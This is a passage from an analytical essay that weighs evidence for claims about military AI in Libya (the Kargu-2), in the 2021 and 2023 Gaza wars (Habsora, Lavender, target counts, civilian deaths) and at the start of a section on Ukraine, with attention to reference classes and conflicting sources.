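| Effect | Autonomous weapons changed the fighting | Unresolved. The Panel credited them together with piloted drones and did not separate the two |
| Outcome | Autonomy helped the government to win in western Libya | Unsupported. The Panel called Turkish technology as a whole decisive |

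Turkish military sources had little reason to invent the drone's use in Libya, since reporting it confirmed a breach of the embargo. The Panel listed many other kinds of Turkish support. Frigates and ground-based air defences took Haftar's aircraft out of the fighting, jammers neutralised his drones, and modern artillery outranged his old tanks. Turkish advisers improved the government's planning, and at least 4,000 Syrian fighters served under its command. This support could explain the government's victory even without the Kargu-2.

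The UN did not report a killing by an autonomous drone, as the text of its report shows. Claims that it did would remain false even if new evidence emerged that a Kargu-2 had killed someone autonomously.

### Counting an unresolved case

A forecaster estimating how often wartime claims about AI hold up needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose results give a starting probability. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes an article that presents the Libyan attack as fact, with no human operating the drone. Anyone who counted cases from such articles would wrongly record the claim as confirmed.

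It would be equally wrong to record the claim as refuted. Evidence should change a forecaster's mind only to the extent that its probability depends on whether the claim is true, which the likelihood ratio measures. Turkey could be expected to deny the claim whether or not it was true. The lack of confirmation is not very informative either, because a drone in autonomous mode leaves few outward signs and no investigator has published an examination of one from Libya. No operator has spoken up in six years, which counts slightly against the claim, but AI's role in the strike at Barisha stayed out of public view for just as long.

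How open claims are counted can change a forecaster's success rate a good deal. Suppose later evidence has confirmed four of a forecaster's ten claims and refuted three, while three remain open. The success rate is 40 per cent if the open claims count as false, 70 per cent if they count as true, and 57 per cent (four out of seven) if they are left out. Leaving them out assumes that they would turn out like the settled ones. They may not, since claims about a setting in a drone's software are harder to check than claims about a destroyed building. It is better to report the 57 per cent together with the range from 40 to 70.

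The levels should also be counted separately. For Libya, that means counting one well-supported claim, that forces used the Kargu-2, and one unresolved claim, that it chose its own targets. Combining them into a single "autonomous attack" would treat evidence that the weapon was used as evidence that it chose its own targets.

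## Gaza 2021: the war the Israeli army called the first AI war

While the Kargu-2 story was spreading, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) was presenting one of its own wars as a breakthrough for AI. From 10 to 21 May 2021 it fought Hamas, which governed Gaza, and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad, almost entirely with aircraft and artillery. The IDF's *Operation Guardian of the Walls* (2021) reports almost 4,400 rockets fired at Israel and more than 1,500 targets struck by the army in Gaza. Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry counted at least 243 Palestinian dead, 66 of them children and teenagers. Twelve civilians and one soldier died in Israel.

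### What the army claimed

Soon after the ceasefire, a senior officer in the Intelligence Corps told The Jerusalem Post that AI had for the first time been a "key component and power multiplier" in the fighting. Ahronheim, in *Israel’s operation against Hamas was the world’s first AI war*, named three programs written by Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. The Gospel recommended targets to the research division of Military Intelligence, which developed them and passed them to the air force. Alchemist used a tablet to warn commanders in the field of possible attacks. Ahronheim did not explain what the third program, Depth of Wisdom, did. Another unit, 9900, compared satellite images to detect changes in the terrain, and its soldiers found 14 rocket launchers next to a school.

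The officer also said that a new targeting centre was producing hundreds of targets during the fighting, which let the army go on "as long as it needs to". Yet the army believed that AI had helped to shorten the war. Both claims could be true, but only the second is about AI's effect on the war. Omer Dagan, who headed the army's digital and data unit, told a technology company's conference that the army had attacked more targets, faster and more accurately, according to CTech's *Israeli military's digital transformation on full display in Gaza conflict*.

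The weakest part of the army's claim was that this war was the first. The US had been using Project Maven in operations since 2017, and it is unclear when Israel started using AI. The Jerusalem Post (2023), after a visit to the army's targeting headquarters, traced the army's use of data mining to 2010. Ynetnews' *IDF expands use of artificial intelligence in Gaza war against Hamas* described the war that began in October 2023 as the army's opportunity to use AI tools "for the first time in combat". The reporter may have meant particular tools, but the phrase is hard to reconcile with what officers had said in 2021.

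The 2021 claims also did not describe software that chose whom to attack. In *Israel’s Targeting AI*, the British defence think tank RUSI judged it unlikely that the Gospel was as sophisticated and autonomous as later reports suggested. This fits Ahronheim's account, in which people turned the software's recommendations into targets.

### How many targets involved AI

The best-known number comes from a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, which reported that the army had used data science to hit 450 targets in the May war. The source was a talk by a Unit 8200 commander at Tel Aviv University. That is roughly 30 per cent of the army's total of 1,500.

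Two Israeli outlets, apparently covering the same talk by a Colonel Yoav who ran the unit's AI centre, gave a lower number. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, he said the new methods "helped produce 200 new target assets". Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* also gives 200. The Post and The Jerusalem Post both mention a squad missile commander and an anti-tank unit among the targets, which suggests a common source. Both numbers could be correct if the software produced 200 new targets and helped with 250 that the army already had, but no published account says so.

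Channel 12, an Israeli broadcaster, also reported 200 new targets in 2021 and said the army had attacked half of them, according to All Israel News' *Israeli soldiers demand to reveal classified intel*.

| Source | What it counted | Number | Share of 1,500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | Targets hit with data science | 450 | 30% |
| The Jerusalem Post and Israel Defense | New targets produced with AI | 200 | 13% |
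| Channel 12 | New targets that the army attacked | About 100 | 7% |

The share could also be far higher. The same All Israel News article covers a petition by more than 100 Unit 8200 veterans. The petition's organiser told Channel 12 that the whole system of gathering targets was based on AI software, and that at least one other reliable source had to confirm each target. On that description, AI had some part in nearly every target the system produced. The share therefore depends on whether one counts all targets that involved the software or only those that people would have missed without it. Only the second count measures what AI added, and nobody has published it.

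AI's share of the targets may also differ from its share of the munitions. The army's total of 1,500 refers to targets, whereas Airwars' *Why did they bomb us* (2021) gives some 1,500 declared air and artillery strikes. A target can be a person, a launcher or a stretch of tunnel, and one target can take several bombs. By 13 May the army had used more than 1,000 munitions on 750 targets, according to Ynetnews' *IDF*. If each of the 450 AI-assisted targets took one munition and each of the other 1,050 took three, AI would account for 30 per cent of the targets but only an eighth of the munitions. If the AI-assisted targets were the tunnels, which took more bombs, the share of munitions would be above 30 per cent.

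Commanders may not have known the true number either. Former officials told the Washington Post that intelligence reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could check the file, but one former senior official said "everything was treated as the same". Unit 8200 could still have kept its own tally, but it would have been counting its own successes.

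The colonel said the method started from people the army had already identified as militants. The software worked out their close circle, calculated features of the people in it, ranked them and applied a threshold. Feedback from intelligence officers improved the algorithm, and other classified systems located the people it had picked. He said this used to take almost a year in some cases. He gave no error rate in either report. A lower threshold yields more targets but also more mistakes. He also said that the systems "go crazy with a lot of edge cases during wartime" and that his unit had updated them 150 times in ten days, so a test of the software before the war would have shown little about the version in use at the end.

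### The strike on the Metro

The biggest single attack of the war was on the Metro, the army's name for Hamas's tunnels under Gaza. Gross (2021) reported the army's figures the next morning. Around midnight on 13 May, some 160 aircraft dropped about 450 missiles on 150 targets in northern Gaza in nearly 40 minutes. (This 450 is a count of missiles and has no known connection with the 450 targets hit with data science.)

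The weight of the bombs is less certain. CUFI's *IDF bombing of Hamas 'metro' smashed miles of tunnels* (2021) cites a television report of 80 tons, while The Nomad Today reports that the army gave a figure of about 500 tons. That is about 180 kilograms a missile at the lower figure and more than a ton at the higher. Heavy bombs would be the natural choice against tunnels, but the army did not publish the mix of weapons, so either figure could be wrong.

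The plan was to kill fighters as well as wreck tunnels. The army had prepared it for at least three years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Metro attack did not go entirely as planned*. The army hinted to the press that a ground invasion had begun, and it placed 20 tanks at the border, so that Hamas's fighters would take up positions in the tunnels, where the bombs would bury them.

Al-Monitor's *No victory picture for Israel in Gaza* reports that Hamas's leaders doubted Israel would risk a ground offensive only days into the war, and reasoned that an invasion would have needed a cabinet discussion and different preparations. According to Al-Monitor, the army had expected hundreds of leaders and fighters in the tunnels, but only a few dozen were there. A later account in the newspaper Maariv, which Alshaer summarised for the Palestinian station Jerusalem24, said that the army had aimed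 to kill 75 to 100 people and that Hamas had ordered its men to stay out. Maariv also said that the army had carried out a limited version of the original plan, which may explain the difference between the two figures.

Estimates of the number of fighters killed fell within days. That Saturday a senior officer said it was "potentially" in the hundreds. The television report said the army believed it had killed dozens. By Saturday afternoon Maariv was quoting army sources who saw no sign that many had died. The Jerusalem Post's article gives an estimate of 300 to 400 killed, but that is more than the health ministry's count of at least 243 for the entire war, and may be the number the planners had hoped to kill. Israel and Hamas have not published an agreed figure, and "at most a few dozen" is probably the safest estimate.

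The army then emphasised the tunnels more. On 16 May, *IDF has destroyed arch-terrorist Mohammed Deif's magnum opus* (Siryoti, 2021) reported that Israel had destroyed the network in less than an hour. On the day of the ceasefire, its spokesman claimed that the army had destroyed about 100 kilometres of tunnels, according to *Israel destroyed 100 km of Hamas tunnels and killed 25 top operatives* (Shoval, 2021). Ahronheim's military sources conceded that the army had not destroyed the entire network but thought Hamas could hardly use it again. No Israeli troops had gone in to inspect the damage.

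Documents that Israel captured in the later war include a Hamas statement that the Metro "was not damaged at all" and that the attack tunnels had suffered only slight damage, according to The Jerusalem Post. Hamas officials had reasons to play down the losses, so the damage could have been much greater. In December 2023 Israeli troops found a tunnel about four kilometres long, the largest discovered in that war up to then. ScheerPost (2023) relays a column by Chaim Levinson of Haaretz, who compared the discovery with the claims of 2021. It is weaker evidence against those claims than it looks, because the network ran to hundreds of kilometres and Hamas had had more than two years to dig and repair.

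Ahronheim's sources said that big-data tools helped fuse years of intelligence into a map of the tunnels' depth, thickness and routes. This was data fusion, and a good map would have helped the pilots aim. But the plan also depended on predicting how Hamas's commanders would react to a bluff, and in none of the accounts did software make that prediction. The tunnels could therefore be nearly empty even if the map was excellent. An investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, republished by AURDIP as *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, found that in Gaza in 2021 the army first tried using carbon monoxide from bunker-busting bombs to kill people underground without knowing exactly where they were. This suggests that the army knew much more about the tunnels than about who was in them.

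The Metro strike is therefore poor evidence either for the claim of an AI war or against the software. It does reflect badly on the officers who announced a success before anyone could check it.

### The drone swarm

Another claim was that Israel had flown the first drone swarm in combat. According to UAS Vision, small groups of quadcopters watched southern Gaza, each drone covering its own patch of ground. When one detected a rocket or mortar launch, armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source. A paratrooper company had trained with the system for a year. Its commander told the Israeli news site Walla that the company had flown more than 30 sorties to collect intelligence and help other drones attack, All Israel News reported.

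Other accounts soon claimed more. OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says the drones were "fully autonomous", attacked targets without human intervention and killed numerous militants. Nothing in the commander's account supports this. A RealClearDefense passage reproduced by NAE says the swarm struck "dozens" of targets, whereas Walla, according to UAS Vision, reported dozens of uses.

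Sources also disagree about whether the drones were a swarm. The RealClearDefense writer admits that little is known about the event but calls it a true swarm, in which drones communicate and make collective decisions. Arthur Holland of UNIDIR thought the systems "probably fall quite far short" of the large, intelligent swarms that could someday disrupt warfare, and called them "a notch up" if confirmed, according to Dunhill (2021), in *First "AI War"*. The two views are compatible, since a few drones sharing out an area could meet a loose definition of a swarm without being very intelligent. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone swarms are coming to the Middle East* adds that the drones worked over a small area where Israel controlled the airspace and apparently faced little jamming. There is good evidence that the drones were used, but not that they were autonomous.

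### The inquiry that Channel 12 reported

Later in 2021, Channel 12's news site reported on a highly critical internal army investigation. The main account in English is The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli intelligence gaps found during last IDF Gaza operation*. The inquiry reportedly found a "detached operational picture". Officers complained of too little intelligence on rocket arrays, anti-tank missiles and snipers. Jets, helicopters and artillery lacked the information they needed to fire effectively. The army also did not know where many Hamas leaders were, and destroyed their homes instead.

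The inquiry also found that officers had given the media an overestimate "detached from an operational reality", and that this had damaged public trust and helped the enemy.

The army's spokesman replied that the army could not comment on the substance because it did not know of this investigation and the channel had refused to give details. He said that all units had carried out their own in-depth inquiries, and that the army's advanced capabilities, some of them new, had destroyed significant Hamas weapons and badly damaged its rocket production. The army insisted that the campaign had succeeded.

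The leaked document would deserve limited trust on its own because only one outlet has seen it, but officers had admitted much of its substance during or just after the war. On 20 May intelligence officials told Zitun, in *IDF*, that they had only partly succeeded in finding hidden long-range rockets and senior leaders. Mohammed Deif, who led Hamas's armed wing, and Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's chief in Gaza, were both still in command. In Ynetnews' *How data and AI drove the IDF operation in Gaza*, military officials said the largest failure of the war was not preventing the rocket barrages.

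The same Ynetnews article describes an attack on the house of a Hamas brigade commander in Rafah. The army said he used it as a command post. He was in a tunnel at the time and his family had moved out, and the people directing the attack waited until the neighbours had left before bombing the house. The attack was precise and the army took care to spare bystanders. It also illustrates the point in the inquiry, because the army knew where the man lived, which is easier to find out than where he was.

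The published accounts of the inquiry do not mention AI. The inquiry's findings are about the intelligence that reached the people firing, which is where a "power multiplier" in intelligence work should have had an effect.

### Why commanders liked the label

The army's intelligence division briefed Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, in 2021. He told the Washington Post that the senior commanders wanted to talk only about "the world's first AI war". The Post's reporters concluded that leaders had seized on the war as a chance to promote their AI work.

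Israeli military officials had reasons to call the 2021 Gaza war the first AI war. Yossi Sariel, who had taken command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, three months before the war, had written a book arguing for AI in intelligence. He was reorganising the unit around engineers, and some former commanders worried about a "religious attitude toward AI" there. Aviv Kohavi, the chief of staff, had appointed him and strongly supported the technology. The intelligence official who spoke to Ynetnews of an "artificial intelligence war" credited Kohavi and the head of Military Intelligence. The claims also had a foreign audience, since officials told the same reporter that the methods would work against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, or even Iran.

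Misztal's remark is one man's recollection more than three years later, but it carries some weight because he favours the technology. It helps to explain why the army used the label within days, when it could not yet have known what the software had achieved. Since people also promote things that work, the claims may still be true.

### What holds up at each level

The Israeli army's use of AI in the war is confirmed. Officers named the systems and described what they did, and the Washington Post's interviews with more than a dozen people, including internal critics, support their accounts. The critics complained that the unit relied too much on the software.

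The claims about output are partly right. The software added perhaps 200 targets during the fighting, by Unit 8200's own count. On 20 May officials told Zitun that the army had almost used up its target bank, though it was creating new targets with AI and other methods. All Israel News repeated a claim that the army had hit in five days what had taken 50 days in 2014. Much of that speed could have come from the target bank and the air force. In February 2021 the army had rehearsed striking up to 3,000 targets in 24 hours, according to the Middle East Forum's *Understanding Israel's Destruction of Hamas' "Metro"*, twice as many as it struck in the whole war.

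The evidence of an effect on the fighting is weak. The strongest case is the strike of 12 May that killed Bassem Issa, the Gaza City brigade commander, and several of Hamas's weapons developers, whom the group would have found hard to replace. But The Jerusalem Post, after its visit in 2023, said only that "maybe" the army would have missed one of them before 2019. There is little sign that rocket fire collapsed. Antebi (2022), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism?*, gives more than 4,360 rockets and mortar shells over twelve days, or about 360 a day, compared with 480 on the heaviest day. Iron Dome, the air defence system, was the main protection for Israeli towns and intercepted 90 per cent of the rockets heading for populated areas.

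No published evidence supports the claim that AI shortened the war. The army did not estimate how long the fighting would otherwise have lasted, and Egypt brokered the ceasefire that ended it. The Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *Operation Guardian of the Walls as a watershed moment in Hamas strategy* records that officials also said Hamas would need years to rebuild its rocket arrays. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, less than two and a half years after the war.

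## Gaza from October 2023: faster target production and what it produced

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and allied groups broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 240 hostages. The attack exposed large gaps in Israeli intelligence on the territory, where officers had thought they could see most of what went on. Misztal, whom the army had briefed on its AI in 2021, told the Washington Post that they believed their sensors gave them "a very good picture". Earlier in 2023 Aviv Kohavi, who had just retired as chief of staff, compared the army's new intelligence systems to the film *The Matrix*.

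Two former senior commanders told the Post that the focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise. They blamed the army's reorganisation of its intelligence work more than errors in the software. By October 2023, 60 per cent of Unit 8200's staff worked in engineering and technical roles, twice the share of a decade earlier. Its leaders had cut Arabic specialists and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. The two men said the custom of letting junior analysts take warnings straight to senior commanders had eroded. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

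Her case also supports a different explanation. Israel had the plan, so intelligence collection had worked. The failure came between the analyst and someone with the power to act. The London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* describes widespread anger in Israel at political and military leaders for ignoring evidence that Hamas was preparing an attack. Those leaders may have ignored it because they thought Hamas had not yet recovered from the 2021 war.

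The commanders who blamed AI spoke anonymously and after the attack, so hindsight or old quarrels may have influenced their accounts. Warnings given beforehand are better evidence. Michael Milshtein, who headed military intelligence's department for Palestinian affairs until 2018, and the retired general Itzhak Brik had argued that investment in surveillance tools was eroding traditional intelligence work. After the attack, Unit 8200 tried to recruit more Arabic-speaking analysts, some to evaluate and criticise the AI systems, according to Ynet's *Man replaced by machine*. The turn to AI probably contributed to the failure, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause.

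### How Habsora and Lavender worked

Both systems drew on the army's intelligence pool, which held intercepted calls and messages, satellite images, drone video, readings from underground seismic sensors, phone numbers and social media profiles.

Each of Habsora's algorithms looked for particular signs of a military site or weapon. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. Habsora combined the algorithms' estimates and gave analysts coordinates to consider. According to RUSI, the army's stated goal was a "complete match" between the software's recommendation and the analyst's own.

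Before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it before it entered the target bank. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reported that the targeting directorate sent approved targets to the air force, the navy or ground commanders, who received them through a phone app called Pillar of Fire.

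Lavender dealt with people, and Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) gives the fullest account of its likely method, positive-unlabelled learning. The algorithm starts from known militants and searches the rest of the population for people who share their characteristics, as in the method that Unit 8200 described for 2021. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phone or address frequently, or being mentioned in Hamas files could raise a person's score.

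The software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and officers set the threshold for a potential target. The rules then required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support the prediction. A third tool, called Where's Daddy?, tracked the phones of marked people and alerted operators when one of them entered a particular place, often the family home. A commander decided whether to strike.

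The weakness of this method is that it has no confirmed examples of people who are not militants, because everyone outside the first group is unlabelled. In a war many civilians flee their homes and change phones, so a trait that marked out militants in peacetime may become common among civilians too. Misztal's organisation found that Habsora had a similar problem in 2021. The training data contained many accepted targets but none of the candidates that analysts had rejected, because the army had not kept them. Misztal told Brumfiel that he hoped the army had since corrected this.

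In its reply to The Guardian, the army denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. But in February 2023 the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. The figure of 200 new targets in that year's war probably comes from the same talk. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. He spoke before the subject became a scandal and had little reason to invent the tool, so the army's denial is hard to accept as worded.

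### A hundred targets a day

Kohavi gave the best-known figures in a June 2023 interview with the Israeli news site Ynet, which The Jewish Press quotes in English. He said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its new targeting directorate generated 100 a day in the 2021 war, and that forces attacked half of them. At that rate, the directorate would generate 36,500 targets a year, 730 times the earlier figure.

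That ratio compares a peacetime year with a few days of war. In a war the enemy fires rockets, moves equipment and talks on the phone, and the army assigns more people to watch, so any method would find targets faster. Kohavi's number also fits badly with Unit 8200's count of 200 targets for the whole 2021 war, a total his rate would reach in two days. Tal Mimran, a lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, gave Brumfiel a more modest estimate: 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and the AI systems about 200 in 10 to 12 days. On his figures the software is 50 to 120 times as fast, which is still a very large gain.

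On 2 November 2023 the army said it had attacked more than 12,000 targets since the war began, according to Ghana News Agency's *Israel says it has hit more than 12,000 targets in Gaza*. In a press release that day it credited Habsora with helping. DefenseMirror's *Over 12,000 Targets in Gaza Attacked* also reports the army's statement, missing from most coverage, that about 1,200 targets had been "criminalized during the fighting". "Criminalized" looks like a literal translation of a military term for establishing that something is a legitimate target. If so, only about a tenth of the 12,000 were new, or some 45 a day, and the rest were already on file, but the wording is too unclear to be sure.

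+972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* collected the army's totals for earlier wars in Gaza, from which daily rates follow.

| War | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The army struck fewer targets per day in the "first AI war" of 2021 than in 2012, years before Habsora existed. It had Habsora in both 2021 and 2023, but struck three times as many targets per day in 2023. The number of strikes evidently depends on much besides the software's speed, such as how many aircraft fly and what commanders are willing to bomb.

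AI made a clearer difference to how long the army could keep striking. Intelligence sources told +972 that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it began with the targets already in its bank. Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that when these ran low, Habsora quickly generated hundreds more and the campaign continued without a pause. In mid-December the army was still hitting up to 250 targets a day. This evidence supports the claim that AI increased output, but not by the multiple Kohavi gave.

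Neither his figure nor the 12,000 measures how good the targets were. That depends on how often a target matched the description in its file and how much its destruction hurt Hamas. The army also began hitting far more of what it calls "power targets", a category that covers high-rise blocks and public buildings. It hit nine in the whole of the 2021 war and 1,329 in the first five days of the 2023 war, half of all the targets it hit in those days. Intelligence sources said the army attacked power targets mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, while the air force's chief of staff said that every attack had a legitimate military target.

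A former intelligence official told +972 that something belonging to Hamas could be found in any building in Gaza, so any high-rise could qualify as a target. Another source, who had worked in the targeting directorate, said his superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Under those conditions, the target count would rise even if the number of worthwhile targets stayed the same.

### What reporters learned about the checks

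+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (April 2024), based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, opens with a book in which Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, had argued for a machine that could turn masses of data into thousands of potential targets. According to the officers, the army had built something close to it, called Lavender. Meyer's *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (2024), published in Fortune, summarised their claims that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew it was only about 90 per cent accurate. Fortune could not verify the accounts.

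According to Ynetnews, the accuracy figure came from the intelligence unit's own check of a random sample. It presumably means that about one in ten of the 37,000 marked people, or 3,700, did not belong to a militant group. It cannot mean that the software misjudged a tenth of all residents, because in a population of one million with 30,000 militants, it would then have marked about 97,000 people who were not militants.

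The true error rate could well be higher than 10 per cent. The unit was comparing the software with its own view of who counted as a militant, so it would not have noticed any fault in that view. Meyer reports that the training data included some civil defence workers. Some soldiers also worried that nobody was checking whether the people marked were still active members.

Analysts did not reliably catch the system's errors. People familiar with it told the Washington Post that at the start of the war the army reduced the required human-derived intelligence from two pieces to one. In some cases poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction, and at times the only check was that the target was male. One person considered halving the work acceptable in a war but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work."

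It is less certain how long each check took. An officer told +972 that staff were often a "rubber stamp" and that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, according to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). The Post's sources said vetting recommendations from Habsora and Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Kahn and colleagues doubt that checks took only seconds. The officer may have been describing how he handled junior suspects, so his figure should not be taken as typical of the whole army. The claim that standards fell has broader support, because intelligence veterans also made it to the London Review of Books. One recalled that his commanders "wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards".

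The army answered that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the two sides are largely describing different things (*Expedient or Reckless*, 2024). The army describes how the tools and procedures are supposed to work, and the officers describe how people used them in the first weeks. This seems right, so the army's statement does not answer the officers' complaint.

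The Post also learned of problems in the software that fed the targeting systems. An internal audit found that some programs for processing Arabic failed to interpret key slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the system could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. Another audit found that a language program was less accurate than a human officer.

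A soldier described a tool for estimating how many civilians remained in an area, which his unit had to use for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It estimated how many people were present from the number of phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided this by the number thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the display turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The tool missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off or out of power, at a time when Israel had cut Gaza's electricity supply. These errors all make a building look emptier than it is.

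The number of residents may also have been wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from a related system, which the army had apparently put online by mistake. The population figures in the data matched a census about ten years old.

The army told the Post it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of AI endangers lives. It said the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate, but it gave no figures for either.

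### The army's list of dead militants

In August 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with The Guardian, described a classified Military Intelligence list. It named 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, 7,330 for certain and 1,570 probably. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead by then, so at least 83 per cent of the dead were not among the militants the army listed as killed or probably killed.

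The true share of civilians could be somewhat lower. Sources told the reporters that the list omits militants whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. But the ministry's total is probably also too low, which could raise the share. An older estimate from the army's Southern Command put dead militants at 17,000, and in January 2025 the departing chief of staff claimed 20,000. Even by those figures, 62 to 68 per cent of the 53,000 were civilians.

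The Southern Command's estimate rested largely on field commanders' reports of how many fighters they had killed, and one intelligence source dismissed it as "tall tales". Meanwhile, Sariel was sending his subordinates a daily graph of militants killed, known as the "war dashboard". Brik said this way of measuring success led officers to lie about the numbers.

When the army first responded to the data in late July, it did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked, it said the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems. It did not explain what was wrong with them, and its first response makes the second less convincing.

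The database cannot show how accurate Habsora or Lavender was, because it includes people killed by ground troops over 19 months of fighting and does not record which deaths followed from an AI recommendation. It is still evidence against the army's November 2023 statement that strikes on Habsora's targets did "minimal harm to those not involved", because the war as a whole did enormous harm to such people.

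The list could also be used to test Lavender in a way that the random sample did not. Sources said that the army had compiled it from the militant groups' own documents. If so, comparing it with the 37,000 people Lavender marked would show how many of those people Hamas and Islamic Jihad counted as members. Nobody has published such a comparison.

The army had killed fewer than one in five of the people on its list. American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 people during the war, more than the army believed it had killed. Hamas had still lost most of its senior command and much of its infrastructure. No public evidence shows how much of the gains or the losses came from targets that AI supplied.

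### The sceptic's forecast

Sceptics of military AI also make predictions that can be checked against later evidence. Noah Sylvia, a RUSI analyst, questioned the first reports on Habsora. He doubted that one AI could take in many kinds of data, weigh the reliability of each source, and produce a finished target with an estimate of civilian deaths.

This part of Sylvia's judgement held up fairly well. The Washington Post's sources described an umbrella program over many narrow algorithms, and a senior officer still had to put each target into the bank. One unit relied on an estimate of civilians that came from simple division. Sylvia's alternative, in which software points to areas of interest and people create the target, was too cautious, because Habsora gave coordinates and, according to +972's sources, automatically recommended attacks on particular homes.

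His predictions about commanders were less accurate. He thought they did not trust military AI enough to give it such a broad role and would want several human sources to cross-check each target, which would use up some of the time saved. The Post later found that the army had relaxed its cross-checks. He also wrote that military lawyers had to sign off on every target, even if there were hundreds in a day.

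Nearly nine months into the war, Sylvia conceded in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many of his assumptions. The high number of strikes suggested to him that people were not thoroughly analysing each target, and he now thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike. He still held that outsiders could not fully verify the reports and that people were to blame for any failure. He also still saw no reason to doubt the army's estimates of civilian deaths, though the Post's account of the phone-counting tool has since provided one.

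The lawyers may have had little time to review each target. The army said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that about ten lawyers were on duty for targeting at a time, which would allow about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time per target. In a comment on the article, a former military lawyer objected that armies do not require legal review of every file, especially in a large war. He may be right about the practice elsewhere, but his objection also weakens Sylvia's original assurance.

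Sylvia was more accurate about the technology than about the army. He expected officers to be as cautious with new software as they are in ordinary times, and did not allow for how they would behave after 7 October.

### What the software changed and what commanders changed

The software sped up the search for possible targets and produced many more of them. It also made it practical to look for tens of thousands of low-ranking members and to learn when they were at home. A security official told +972 that the army had not regularly marked junior members' homes for bombing before.

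Commanders decided to attack those homes and how many other people they would accept killing. Mimran told the Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. In this war, soldiers told the Israeli group Breaking the Silence that it was about 15 for a low-level militant, and The New York Times reported 20. +972's sources said the army had authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. The IDF replied that its legal policy had not changed and that it assesses each strike individually.

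Five sources told +972 that the target file listed the expected number of civilian deaths before an attack on a private home. Where that estimate was right, a person had seen the number and approved the strike, so the deaths were not a software mistake. Commanders also chose Lavender's threshold, reduced the number of sources required, and in many cases stopped firing warning shots at roofs.

The software and the looser limits reinforced each other. A list of 37,000 mostly junior suspects would have been of little use to the air force under the 2014 limits, and the army would have had trouble finding so many people to attack under the 2023 limits without the software. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used each tool, so outsiders cannot tell how many deaths resulted from each change.

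In the first week, the army was still using the bank of targets it had built up before the war, so it had the least need to produce new ones quickly. By 13 October its attacks had killed more than 1,000 Palestinians, including hundreds of children. Faster target production can explain few of those deaths, though it helped the army keep up the bombing in the following weeks.

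## Ukraine: software said to have tipped the balance

In Ukraine, commentators credited software with helping a smaller army beat a larger one, a harder task than in Gaza, where the army with the software was also by far the stronger. Russia invaded in February 2022 and failed to take Kyiv, and that autumn Ukraine won back most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. Few experts had expected this, and software was one of the explanations offered.

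### What Ignatius and Karp said

In December 2022 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius published "How the algorithm tipped the balance in Ukraine". He described a secret digital campaign and called it "a big reason David is beating Goliath here", according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine employs AI to strike Russian positions* (2022). General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the newspaper that tenacity and will, as well as the latest technology, gave the Ukrainians "a decisive advantage".

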